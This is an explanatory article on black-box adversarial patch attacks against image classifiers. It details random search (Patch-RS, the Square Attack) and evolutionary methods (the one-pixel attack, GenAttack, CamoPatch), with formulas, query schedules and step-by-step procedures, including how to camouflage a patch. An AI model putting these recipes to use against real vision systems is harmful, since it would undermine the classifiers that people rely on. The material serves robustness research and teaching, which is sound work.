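# Evolutionary and random-search optimization of adversarial patches from model confidence scores

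## What does an attacker who sees only confidence scores have to solve?

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has chosen to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. The rest of the image is unchanged, and the patch can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed one as a sticker and put it on a table beside a banana. A classifier that had labelled the scene a banana with 97% confidence then labelled it a toaster with 99% confidence.

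Brown and his co-authors could read the classifier's weights, so they could calculate how to change each pixel of the patch. An attacker without the weights can still submit a picture, read the confidence scores, alter the patch and submit again. Researchers call this a score-based attack. Random search and evolutionary algorithms are ways of choosing the next alteration, and people usually judge them by how many pictures the attacker has to submit before the classifier errs.

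### The classifier and its scores

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Most experiments on score-based patches use classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, with every photograph resized to 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, so the classifier takes 150,528 numbers and returns 1,000 scores.

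The raw scores are the logits, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$\pi_r = \frac{e^{f_r}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}$$

Exact probabilities give an attacker almost as much information as logits. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference of the two logits, so the attacker can work out every logit difference. Rounding removes some of this information. In a two-class classifier, for example, the leading probability rounds to 1.00 at two decimals whether the logits are 8 or 10 apart, so an attacker who has narrowed the gap from 10 to 8 sees no change.

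### The patched image and the search problem

Let $x$ be the clean image, $p$ an array of the same size that holds the patch's pixels in the chosen place, and $m$ a mask that is 1 at every pixel under the patch and 0 elsewhere. The patched image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Under the patch the old picture disappears completely, and outside it nothing changes. Many papers write the attacked image as $x+\delta$ instead, which is the same thing with $\delta = m\odot(p-x)$. In 2023 Williams and Li, in *CamoPatch*, put the restriction on $\delta$ as a count: at most 1,600 pixels may differ from the original. How far each of them may differ has no limit except the range from 0 to 1.

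For a square patch of side $s$ on an image $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high, the attacker picks the colour values $\theta$ of the patch and the position $(i,j)$ of its corner:

$$\min_{\theta,\,i,\,j}\; L\big(f(x'(\theta,i,j))\big),\qquad \theta\in[0,1]^{s\times s\times 3},\quad i\in\{0,\dots,w-s\},\quad j\in\{0,\dots,h-s\}$$

$L$ is a loss, a single number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal.

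The attacker also has a limit on how often they may evaluate $f$. Each image scored is one query, so a batch of 30 images is 30 queries. The query budget is the largest number of queries the attack may use on one task. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) includes this budget in its definition of a score-based attack, which requires the attacker to find a misclassified image with no more than $n$ queries. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) lists delay, money and the rate limits that a service may impose as practical reasons for counting queries. An attack's success rate is the share of attacked images on which it reaches its goal within the budget. Williams and Li instead report the after-attack accuracy, the share of attacked images that the classifier still gets right. If the classifier got all of them right before the attack, this is 100% minus the success rate.

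### Two losses, and an example with three classes

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. For this goal Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, use the margin loss, the score of the true class $y$ minus the highest score of any other class:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = f_y(x') - \max_{r\neq y} f_r(x')$$

It is negative exactly when some other class has overtaken the true one, that is, when the classifier is wrong. A targeted attack wants one chosen wrong label $t$, and there the same paper uses the cross-entropy loss:

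$$L_{\text{CE}} = -f_t(x') + \log\sum_r e^{f_r(x')}$$

This is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, so lowering it means raising that probability.

Suppose a classifier knows only bananas, lemons and toasters, and the clean image shows a banana. The attacker tries two patches, A and B, and gets these (invented) logits back:

| Image | Banana | Lemon | Toaster | Margin loss, true class banana | Cross-entropy loss, target toaster |
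|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.73 |
| Patch A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.67 |
| Patch B | 2.6 | 3.1 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 2.46 |

Patch A fails because the model still scores banana highest. But the patch cuts banana's lead from 1.5 to 0.2, so the attacker knows A is worth keeping and improving. An attacker who saw only the predicted label would get "banana" both times and learn nothing from the comparison.

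With patch B the margin is 2.6 − 3.1 = −0.5, so the classifier predicts "lemon" and an untargeted attack has succeeded. An attack targeting "toaster" has not yet succeeded, although toaster's probability has risen from 2.4% to 8.5%, which lowers the cross-entropy loss. This loss doesn't cross a fixed threshold when the attack succeeds, so a targeted attacker also has to check whether the target has the top score.

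For untargeted attacks, Gupta and colleagues instead minimize the probability of the originally predicted class, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided. This loss usually moves together with the margin, but it can rank candidates differently. It ranks probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 (original class first) above 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, even though only the second set fools the classifier. A search using this loss could therefore use up queries lowering the original class's probability without any other class overtaking it. The margin loss avoids this mismatch at the decision boundary because it reaches zero where the prediction changes. How much the difference matters in practice is an empirical question.

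### Whole-number positions, near-continuous colours and no slope

Position is a pair of whole numbers. The colour values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, or on 256 levels in an ordinary image file, which is close enough to continuous. An optimizer thus faces a mixed problem, and its size depends on the patch. Three patch sizes recur in the experiments, all on 224 × 224 images:

| Patch | Pixels | Share of the image | Colour values | Possible positions |
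|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 0.8% | 1,200 | 42,025 |
| 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 3.2% | 4,800 | 34,225 |
| 50 × 50 | 2,500 | 5.0% | 7,500 | 30,625 |

Croce and colleagues use the 20 × 20 patch for untargeted attacks and the 40 × 40 patch for targeted attacks. Both are image-specific, so the attack optimizes a patch and its position for one image. Their 50 × 50 patch is universal, meaning it should work on many images, including images the attacker did not use to make it.

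Exhaustive search is infeasible. Trying a single fixed 20 × 20 patch in every position would take 42,025 queries, over four times the 10,000 that Croce and colleagues allow for a whole untargeted attack. Trying every possible patch in a single position would take $2^{1200}$ queries, a number with 362 digits, even if each colour value could only be 0 or 1.

A patch's position is hard to optimize even for an attacker who has gradients. The gradient shows how the loss changes when a pixel's color changes slightly, but a patch on this grid can move only by whole pixels. LOAP, a white-box patch attack that Rao, Stutz and Schiele published in 2020, therefore searches for a position by trial. As Croce and colleagues describe it, LOAP improves the pixels with a gradient step, then tries shifting the patch a few pixels horizontally or vertically, and keeps a shift that improves the loss.

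The attacker also cannot reliably settle position and colours one after the other, because the best place for a patch depends on what is in it. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) reports that searching over both at once worked better than alternating between them or handling them in two steps. Those experiments attacked face recognition, and the methods differed in more than the order of their steps, so they only loosely support the same claim about ImageNet. In *IMPACT*, Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) also search over the patch's shape and the number of separate pieces.

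The third difficulty is that the attacker knows the loss only at the points they have queried. Each query returns the loss for one patch in one position, but not the slope. The attacker could estimate the slope by changing one colour value at a time and comparing each result with the loss for the unchanged patch. For a 20 × 20 patch, this takes 1,200 queries, plus one for the unchanged patch, to find the direction of a single step.

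An attacker can use fewer queries by estimating the gradient. The attacker nudges all the colour values at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and uses the difference between the two losses to calculate the slope along that line. Averaging over several directions gives a rough gradient. When Croce and colleagues adapted LOAP to work without the weights, each step used five random directions and so ten queries, plus one more to test a shift of the patch. Random search and evolutionary algorithms don't use the slope. They only compare two or more candidates to find which has the lower loss, and this works just as well for a position as for a colour.

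### Between full access and a bare label

A white-box attacker can read the weights and compute exact gradients without using any queries. A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label. A score-based attacker falls between the two. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as generally stronger than decision-based ones and harder to defend against. The banana example shows why, since a score-based attacker can see the margin change long before the label does.

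*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) says that an attack needs dozens of queries when it can see scores and thousands when it can see only labels. The figure for scores is too low for patches. The paper's example is Square Attack, which can slightly change every pixel in the image, while a patch limited to 1% or 3% of the image has far fewer pixels to change.

An attacker with score access may not see all 1,000 scores, and *Random Logit Scaling* also counts attackers who see only some of the probabilities. The top two scores are enough for an untargeted attack, because they give the margin between the true class and its closest rival until the true class loses the lead, at which point the attack has succeeded. A targeted attacker needs the target class's score, which a list of the top five classes will usually omit at the start. Williams and Li concede that real systems may not reveal their output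 probabilities at all. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first investigation of patch attacks that use only the predicted labels.

An attacker can also use a transfer attack, which doesn't require querying the target model. The attacker makes a patch using a substitute model whose weights they have, and hopes that it also fools the target. Brown and his co-authors used this method against models they could not see inside.

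### From substitute models to direct search

Brown and his co-authors wanted a universal patch. They defined an operator $A(p,x,l,t)$ that rotates or scales a patch $p$ according to a transformation $t$ and pastes it onto image $x$ at location $l$. Then they used gradients to look for the patch that does best on average over random images, transformations and locations:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

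Here $\hat y$ is the target class, which is "toaster" in their demonstration. To test a patch on an unseen model, they trained it jointly on four ImageNet classifiers and tried it on a fifth.

The transfer attack worked, but Brown and colleagues note that reliable success in this setting takes a much larger patch than fooling a known model on a single image. Their printed patch had some effect on a phone app they had not trained against, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. Croce and colleagues later found that 50 × 50 patches made on one network nearly always fooled that network on new images but almost never fooled a network of a different design. This comparison used one substitute network at a time, while Brown and colleagues had used four, so it may understate how well patches can transfer. Still, a transfer attacker cannot know beforehand whether a patch will work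 on the target.

An attacker who searches using the target's own scores needs no substitute model, because every query tests the patch on the target itself. Fawzi and Frossard used this idea in 2016, shortly before the work of Brown and colleagues, when they randomly sampled the positions and shapes of single-colour rectangles to find ones that would mislead a classifier. *PatchAttack* (2020) added textures to the patch and tuned it with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which choices to make. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) applies the same formulation to object detectors, searching over the patch's pixels, location and size using the confidences that a detector attaches to the boxes it draws. Patch-RS, the patch attack by Croce and colleagues, tunes the pixels and position by random search alone, without a substitute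 model or a learned policy.

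## How does random search tune a patch and its position?

Random search works on one candidate at a time. The attacker makes a random change to the patch, submits the new image, and keeps the change if the loss has fallen. If it hasn't, the attacker goes back to the previous patch and tries a different change. Rastrigin introduced the method in 1963. Let $z_q$ be the candidate after $q$ steps and $\mathcal D$ the sampling distribution, which is the rule for drawing the next change $u$. One step is then

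$$u\sim\mathcal D(z_q),\qquad z_{q+1}=\arg\min_{z\,\in\,\{z_q,\;z_q+u\}} L(z)$$

The attacker already knows $L(z_q)$ from an earlier query, so each step takes one query, compared with eleven for a step of LOAP with an estimated gradient. Random search starts every proposal from the best patch so far, rather than submitting a series of unrelated random patches.

Most proposals fail, and how many fail depends on the sampling distribution. In Rastrigin's original scheme, described in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), every change has the same length and a uniformly random direction. This works poorly for images because they have so many dimensions. A 20 × 20 patch has 1,200 colour values, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction of steepest descent. A short random step typically changes the loss by only about 3% ($1/\sqrt{1200}$) as much as an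 equally long step in the steepest direction, and half the time it makes the loss worse. The attacker does better by proposing changes that are likely to affect the network's output.

### Why the changes are square

The Square Attack, which is not a patch attack, may change each colour value in the image by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, set to 0.05 in the main ImageNet tests. All four researchers behind it later worked on Sparse-RS, which adapted its approach to patches.

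The attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each colour channel by $\varepsilon$ at random. At every step, the attacker picks a square somewhere in the image and a random sign for each channel, then sets each channel of every pixel in the square to its original value plus or minus $\varepsilon$, according to that channel's sign. The attacker keeps the square if the margin loss falls. The squares shrink as the attack goes on.

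The search uses squares because of how convolutional networks process images. The first layer slides small filters over the picture, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it. A change can affect this sum most when it covers all of those pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of changed pixels, a square completely covers the most filter positions. With 36 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, for instance, a 6 × 6 square covers 16 positions, a 4 × 9 rectangle covers 14, and a 2 × 18 strip covers none.

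This shows only how much the first layer could change, not that the loss will fall. But the experiments also favor squares. On ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 93 with rectangles of random proportions. It needed 339 when it scattered the same number of changed pixels over the image, so keeping the pixels together evidently matters far more than the exact shape.

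Using one sign per channel helps too. When the attack drew a separate sign for every pixel in the square, the average rose from 73 to 153 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to neighbouring pixels often having similar slopes. If the slope is the same across a 10 × 10 square, 100 equal changes have 100 times the effect of one, while 100 changes with random signs mostly cancel and have only about 10 times the effect.

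### Patch-RS, step by step

A patch attacker has no $\varepsilon$ to respect and can paint the pixels any colour. Croce and colleagues therefore let each square take one of the eight colours at the corners of the RGB cube, where every channel is fully off or fully on: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, magenta and cyan. Patch-RS then runs as follows:

1. Start with a black patch and paint 1,000 squares on it, one over another, with random sizes, places and corner colours. Put the patch at a random position and submit the image.
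2. Pick a random square inside the patch, paint it in a random corner colour and submit the image. Keep the new patch if the loss is lower.
3. After four such updates, try a new position. Shift the whole patch by a random number of pixels horizontally and vertically, stopping at the edge of the image, and keep the new position if the loss is lower.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with smaller squares and shorter shifts until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.
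5. When the squares have shrunk to single pixels and half of the remaining queries are gone, stop repainting whole pixels. Step 2 now switches one colour channel of one pixel on or off.

The 1,000 squares at the start use only one query, because the attacker submits nothing until all of them are drawn. In the code that Croce and colleagues released, these squares are 1 to 4 pixels wide for a 20 × 20 patch. Their average area is 7.5 pixels, so they cover each pixel about 19 times on average. Hardly any of the original black remains, and the search starts from a mosaic of small, saturated blocks. Both this starting patch and the single-channel changes slightly improved the results over a version that used the unaltered Square Attack inside the patch.

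The single-channel changes make the last part of the search finer. Turning a magenta pixel white, for example, switches on only its green channel. Each of the 400 pixels in a 20 × 20 patch could take seven other corner colours, so there are 2,800 ways to repaint one pixel, but only 1,200 ways to switch one channel.

The code also rejects any change that leaves the loss the same. Repainting a pixel in its existing colour would therefore waste a query, and a random corner colour has a one-in-eight chance of matching the old one, so for single-pixel updates the code redraws the colour until it differs. The only exception to the rule that the loss must fall is for targeted attacks, where the code accepts any image that gives the target class the highest score, since the attack has then reached its goal.

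For untargeted attacks, the paper describes updating the patch's position every fifth step, but the code's default is every fourth. With 10,000 queries, this gives about 2,000 attempts to move the patch under the paper's schedule and about 2,500 under the code's. For targeted attacks, both use every tenth step.

### The two schedules

Two numbers control how far a proposal may depart from the current patch. The first, $\alpha$, is the share of the patch's area covered by the square that one update repaints. For a patch of side $s$, this square has side $\sqrt{\alpha}\,s$. In an untargeted attack, $\alpha$ starts at 0.4, and with a budget of 10,000 queries it halves after queries 10, 50, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. Croce and colleagues took this schedule from the Square Attack, whose paper lists the same steps except the one at 500.

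The second number is the largest shift $d_q$ allowed in each direction after $q$ queries. On an image $w$ pixels wide, with a budget of $N$ queries, it falls in a straight line:

$$d_q = 0.75\,w\left(1-\frac{q}{N}\right)$$

For a 20 × 20 patch on a 224 × 224 image, the schedules give these values:

| Queries | Share of patch repainted | Side by the formula (pixels) | Side in the released code (pixels) | Largest shift at start of stage (pixels) |
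|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 40% | 12.6 | 12 | 168 |
| 10–50 | 20% | 8.9 | 8 | 168 |
| 50–200 | 10% | 6.3 | 6 | 167 |
| 200–500 | 5% | 4.5 | 4 | 165 |
| 500–1,000 | 2.5% | 3.2 | 3 | 160 |
| 1,000–2,000 | 1.25% | 2.2 | 2 | 151 |
| 2,000–4,000 | 0.63% | 1.6 | 1 | 134 |
| 4,000–6,000 | 0.31% | 1.1 | 1 | 101 |
| 6,000–8,000 | 0.16% | 0.8 | 1, one channel | 67 |
| 8,000–10,000 | 0.08% | 0.6 | 1, one channel | 34 |

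The square is about 13 pixels wide at the start, about 9 after query 10 and about 2 after query 1,000. Because the code rounds the side length down, the square shrinks to a single pixel after query 2,000 and the single-channel changes start at query 6,000.

The maximum shift shrinks much more slowly. Halfway through the budget, the patch can still jump 84 pixels in each direction, more than a third of the image's width. Patch-RS needed a median of about 430 queries per image in the untargeted tests, and at that point the limit is still 161 pixels. The position search therefore never becomes local in a typical successful attack, and short shifts matter only in attacks that run for thousands of queries.

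Because the patch stops at the image's edge, early position updates try the borders far more often than a uniform choice among the 42,025 positions would. At the start of the attack, the patch can shift by up to 168 pixels in each direction, but a patch in the middle of the picture has only 102 pixels of room on each side, so about 64% of the proposed shifts leave it touching at least one edge. Whether this hurts the attack depends on the image. A patch at the border usually misses the main object, although Croce and colleagues also fooled classifiers by changing only a thin frame around the picture.

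For targeted attacks, the patch is 40 × 40 pixels, $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and the budget is 50,000 queries. The first squares are again about 13 pixels wide, because $\sqrt{0.1}\times 40$ equals $\sqrt{0.4}\times 20$. The attack halves $\alpha$ at five times the query counts given above and uses about 5,000 queries to tune the position. Croce and colleagues give position a smaller share of the queries here because there are more queries in total, more pixels to tune and fewer places to put the patch.

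The schedules scale with the query budget, so an attacker has to choose the budget in advance. With a budget of 1,000 queries, the squares shrink to single pixels after about 200 queries, compared with about 2,000 for a budget of 10,000. The success rate at query 1,000 of a 10,000-query run therefore doesn't measure the success rate of an attack planned for 1,000 queries.

### Large steps early, small steps late

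In an idealized patch, each of the 1,200 colour values has one setting, 0 or 1, that helps the attack. All the values matter equally, and the helpful settings follow no pattern. A random starting patch has about 600 values right. Repainting a 12 × 12 square sets 432 values at once, with almost an even chance that more of them will be right than before. When more are right, the gain is about 12 values on average. Switching a single value also succeeds half the time, but gains only one.

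Now suppose the search has reached 1,080 right values out of 1,200. A 12 × 12 square contains about 389 right values, and repainting it at random would leave about 216, so the attacker would reject practically every such proposal. Switching a single value still helps one time in ten, which makes it a better use of a query at this stage than the large square, although the large square was better at the start.

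A real classifier doesn't treat colour values as independent, and neighbouring pixels often need similar changes, so squares stay useful for longer than in this example. Croce and colleagues tested the principle on a related attack that changes up to 150 separate pixels anywhere in the image. The success rate stayed high when they kept the steps small throughout, but the median number of queries rose; keeping the steps large lowered the success rate. This is only indirect evidence for patches, though the same reasoning applies to them.

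The attack seems less sensitive to the exact starting size. In the Square Attack's tests on ResNet-50, Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the share of the image changed in the first step from 1.25% to 40%, and the average number of queries stayed below 140. This helps an attacker who has too few queries to tune the attack itself.

### Respecting the constraints

Random search keeps a patch within its limits by proposing only allowed changes. The attacker places each new square inside the patch, gives it a valid colour and stops the patch from shifting past the image's edge. A gradient method usually has to take a step first and then find the nearest allowed image, which is easy only for the colour limits.

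The benefit is largest when the main difficulty is choosing which pixels to change. When the attacker could alter any 50 pixels, VGG-16-BN, another convolutional network, misclassified 98.2% of images under random search. The best white-box attack under the same limit reached 87.0%, even though it had exact gradients. With patches, however, white-box LOAP beats Patch-RS, plausibly because a patch has only one position to choose but hundreds of colour values to tune, and gradients are good at tuning them.

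Croce and colleagues also choose to restrict the patch to corner colours, reasoning that larger changes should fool the classifier sooner. If the loss were a linear function of the colours, some corner patch would always be among the best ones. This isn't guaranteed for a real network, and Patch-RS cannot produce a grey or pastel patch even where one would work better.

### How the search gets stuck

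Random search is greedy, meaning that it never accepts a temporary loss. In an invented example, the margin is 0.20. Repainting one pixel would raise it to 0.23 and repainting another would raise it to 0.22, but repainting both would lower it to −0.05 and fool the classifier. The attacker tries each pixel separately and rejects both changes. A larger square could change both pixels at once if they lie close together and need the same colour, but this is no longer possible once the updates have shrunk to single pixels.

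The search can get stuck on position in a similar way, because Patch-RS changes either the pixels or the position in one query, never both. After a few hundred updates, the pixels suit the patch's current position. A somewhat different patch might work better elsewhere, but moving the existing one there could raise the loss, and the attacker would then undo the move before adjusting any pixels. Long shifts let the patch reach distant positions, but they don't solve this problem. They probably help most early on, before the pixels have adapted much to the patch's position.

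The available theory gives only a limited guarantee. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search on a smooth loss without constraints approaches a critical point, where the slope is zero. After $T$ steps, the smallest expected slope so far is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. But a critical point can be a local minimum where the classifier is still right. The proof also requires the random changes to have some overlap with every possible direction, and the Square Attack's own updates don't meet this condition. On a 2 × 2 square, for example, a uniform change has no overlap with a checkerboard pattern, because the pluses and minuses cancel. The proof does cover a version that uses a separate random sign for every pixel, but that version needed about twice as many queries.

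Croce and colleagues have a more encouraging result for a case without traps. They consider a linear classifier with $d$ input values, of which the attacker may change $k$. The attacker repeatedly swaps one chosen value for another at random and keeps the swap if the loss falls. The expected number of queries until all $k$ choices are among the $m$ most useful values is less than

$$(d-k)\,k\,\frac{\ln k+2}{m-k}$$

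With $d=150{,}528$, $k=150$ and $m=15{,}000$, this is about 10,650 queries. Measuring the effect of every value separately would take 150,528. The search needs fewer queries because it accepts any 150 values in the top tenth instead of requiring the best 150. The formula doesn't predict how many queries Patch-RS will need, because a real network is only approximately linear in a small region around an image, and a patch attacker can't pick pixels from all over the picture.

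It is hard to tell from Patch-RS's failures how often it gets stuck, since some of those searches may have just needed more time. But better patches existed for many of the images, since white-box LOAP succeeded on about 10 percentage points more images than Patch-RS on VGG-16-BN and about 3 points more on ResNet-50.

The simplest remedy is to start again from another random patch, which takes more queries. To attack specially hardened classifiers of handwritten digits, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the Square Attack 50 times with up to 20,000 queries each, or up to a million per image. An attacker limited to 10,000 queries could make two runs of 5,000, each shrinking the squares twice as fast as a single run of 10,000 would.

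## How do evolutionary algorithms tune a patch?

An attacker can restart a random search that gets stuck, but this discards the patch from the first run. Many evolutionary algorithms instead keep several candidate patches at once and build new ones from those that have done best so far. The candidates form a population, each round of new ones is a generation, and a candidate's fitness is a number that measures how close it comes to the attacker's goal.

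Every new candidate still requires a query, so a large population uses up the query budget in a few generations. Some evolutionary algorithms, including CamoPatch, keep only one candidate, which makes them hard to tell apart from random search.

### Differential evolution and the one-pixel attack

In differential evolution, each candidate is a list of numbers. To challenge a candidate $z$, the attacker picks three others at random, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and computes

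$$v = a + F\,(b-c)$$

This is the mutation step, and $F$ is a fixed scale factor. Next comes crossover, which mixes $v$ with $z$. For each number $j$ in the list,

$$u_j=\begin{cases}v_j & \text{with probability } C\\ z_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attacker then submits the image for $u$. In the selection step, $u$ replaces $z$ if its loss is lower, and otherwise $z$ stays.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, used this method to fool classifiers by changing a single pixel, which is the smallest possible patch. A candidate has five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. With $F = 0.5$, as in their attack, one mutation might look like this (the numbers are invented):

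| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 100 | 60 | 200 | 40 | 30 |
| $b$ | 120 | 80 | 250 | 100 | 10 |
| $c$ | 90 | 100 | 150 | 60 | 50 |
| $b-c$ | 30 | −20 | 100 | 40 | −40 |
| $v=a+0.5(b-c)$ | 115 | 50 | 250 | 60 | 10 |

The mutation moves and recolours the pixel in the same query, which Patch-RS never does. Su et al. leave out crossover, so the attack compares $v$ directly with $z$. If the true class has a probability of 0.62 with the old pixel and 0.55 with the new one, the new pixel replaces the old one.

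Their paper prints a plus sign between $b$ and $c$, which must be a misprint. Candidates start at random positions across an image 227 pixels wide, so their average column is about 114. With a plus sign, the average child would land at about column 228, just outside the image.

The attack uses 400 candidates and runs for up to 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries. Su and colleagues tried it on 150 ImageNet images against AlexNet, an early convolutional network. It succeeded on 16.04% of them, with an average of 25,600 queries, or 64 generations. Trying all eight corner colours at each of the 51,529 positions would have taken 412,232 queries.

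The average probably overstates what an attacker needs. The attack stopped early only when the true class's probability fell below 5%, and AlexNet could start giving a wrong label well before that. In the successful images, the wrong label had an average probability of only 22.91%.

Su and colleagues had more success on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 images in ten classes. Changing one pixel caused a misclassification for 22.60% to 35.20% of the images, depending on the network. On a noisier version of CIFAR-10, the figures were 63.53% to 72.85%, but those included images that the network already got wrong. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) later used the same settings but excluded such images.

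On the noisier images, the researchers also compared differential evolution with choosing pixels at random. Random pixels fooled the three networks on 49.70%, 41.72% and 15.57% of images, compared with 68.71%, 72.85% and 63.53% for differential evolution. The paper is inconsistent about the random method's budget, which it gives first as 100 tries per image and then as 80,000 evaluations, the same as for differential evolution. With only 100 tries, the random method would have had a tiny fraction of the queries. In either case, each random pixel was chosen independently of the one before, so the test doesn't compare differential evolution with a random search that builds on its best candidate.

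### What the differences do

The term $b-c$ sets the size of each step, so the attacker doesn't need a fixed schedule like the one in Patch-RS. At the start, two candidates on a 227-pixel-wide image are 76 columns apart on average, so with $F=0.5$ a typical horizontal move is 38 pixels. When the population gathers around one good pixel, the differences shrink and the moves get shorter.

Selection slows this gathering down. A new candidate can replace only the one it challenges, so a very good pixel can't immediately displace all the others. Several promising positions can survive for many generations while their colours improve.

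The method is harder to use on a larger patch. Without crossover, each child is a weighted sum of three existing candidates, with weights $1$, $F$ and $-F$, which add up to 1. Apart from rounding and clipping, a population of 400 can therefore only reach a 399-dimensional slice of the search space. This doesn't matter for a single pixel, which is described by five numbers. A 20 × 20 patch with free colours needs 1,202, including two for its position, and the best patch almost certainly lies outside the slice. Crossover removes the restriction because it takes each number separately from the parent or the mutant, but the attacker still has to tune all 1,202 numbers using only comparisons between candidates.

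*Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) changed five pixels in CIFAR-10 images, using a fitness function that also discourages large colour changes. The average change was 19.39 levels per colour channel, compared with 123 to 145 for the one-pixel attack on the same kind of image. CamoPatch is also designed both to fool the classifier and to look like the original picture, but it handles the two goals separately.

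### Genetic algorithms and GenAttack

A genetic algorithm also keeps a population, but it makes a child by combining two parents and then changing the result at random. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, used one for targeted attacks. GenAttack isn't a patch attack. It adds faint noise to the whole image, changing each colour value by at most 0.05 on ImageNet. It does show what recombination involves and what it costs:

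1. Make six copies of the image, each with different random noise, and query all six.
2. Compute each copy's fitness, the logarithm of the target's probability divided by the total probability of all other classes. Stop if the best copy gets the target label.
3. Pass the best copy to the next generation unchanged, so that the search never loses it.
4. Make five children. For each, draw two parents at random, with fitter copies more likely to be drawn.
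5. Take each colour value of the child from one parent or the other.
6. Add new random noise to some of the child's values, clip them to the allowed range and return to step 2.

The formula printed for step 5 takes each value from parent 1 with a probability equal to parent 1's fitness divided by the sum of both parents' fitness. But fitness is negative as long as the target's probability is below one half, and when both parents have negative fitness, the formula favors the worse one. If the better parent has a fitness of −2 and the worse one −6, only a quarter of the values come from the better parent. Alzantot and colleagues presumably meant to use the selection probabilities from step 4, which are always positive.

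GenAttack reached the target label on all 100 ImageNet images against Inception-v3, another convolutional network. It had a limit of a million queries per image and used a median of 11,081, or about 1,850 generations at six queries each. A basic version of the same genetic algorithm needed 97,493 queries. The faster version draws the noise on a coarser grid and enlarges it to fit the image, which leaves fewer numbers to tune. It also makes mutations rarer and smaller whenever 100 generations pass without an improvement.

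Most of GenAttack's efficiency thus came from a smaller search space and better-chosen steps, which a random search can also use. Alzantot and colleagues tested different population sizes and mutation rates but didn't test the attack without crossover, so their results don't show whether combining two parents helped.

Crossover could easily make patches worse. Suppose one parent has its patch on a dog's head and the other has its patch on the grass. A child that takes its position from one parent and half its pixels from the other gets pixels that suited a different place. Mixing pixel by pixel would also break up the solid blocks of colour that worked well in the Square Attack. An attacker could instead swap whole blocks between patches in similar positions, but only if the population contains such patches.

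### An evolution strategy: CamoPatch

Williams and Li's CamoPatch does not use recombination. Its (1+1) evolution strategy creates one offspring from one parent per query and keeps the better of the two, which is the same loop as in random search. It is called an evolution strategy mainly because it creates the offspring by adding random noise to numerical parameters, whereas Patch-RS repaints squares.

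The parameters describe circles. A CamoPatch patch consists of 100 semi-transparent circles drawn one over another on a black square of 40 × 40 pixels. Each circle has seven numbers between 0 and 1:

- two for the position of its centre
- one for its radius
- three for its red, green and blue values
- one for its transparency

The attacker therefore tunes 700 numbers instead of the patch's 4,800 colour values. Transparency lets the circles blend into colours that none of them has. A half-transparent red circle on black gives a dark red, $(0.5, 0, 0)$, and a half-transparent blue circle over that gives a purple, $(0.25, 0, 0.5)$. The photograph doesn't show through, because the black square covers it. Any resemblance between the patch and what it covers comes from circles that the search has found to imitate it.

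At the start, the attacker draws all 700 numbers and the patch's position uniformly at random. Most queries after that test a change to the circles. The attacker takes the parent's parameters $\delta$ and adds Gaussian noise:

$$\delta' = \delta + \sigma\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\qquad \sigma=0.1$$

About two thirds of the values drawn from this distribution lie between −0.1 and 0.1. A change of 0.1 moves a circle's centre by 4 pixels, if the coordinates span the patch, or shifts a colour by about 26 of the 256 levels in an image file. Larger steps, with $\sigma=0.3$, did somewhat worse: VGG-16 classified 11.66% of images correctly after the attack, compared with 9.64% for $\sigma=0.1$. Williams and Li also tried 300 circles, or 2,100 numbers. None of those versions were among their four best configurations, and they conclude that the evolution strategy works poorly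 with so many circles.

### First fool the classifier, then hide the patch

For most patch attacks, the job is done when the classifier gives the wrong label. CamoPatch goes on to make the patch less visible. It measures visibility by the distance between the patch $p$ and the part of the image $x$ that it covers:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{\text{patch}}(p-x)^2}$$

The sum runs over every colour value in the patch. After each change to the circles, the attacker compares parent and offspring:

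- If neither fools the classifier, the one with the lower loss survives.
- If only one of them fools the classifier, that one survives.
- If both do, the one with the smaller distance $D$ survives.

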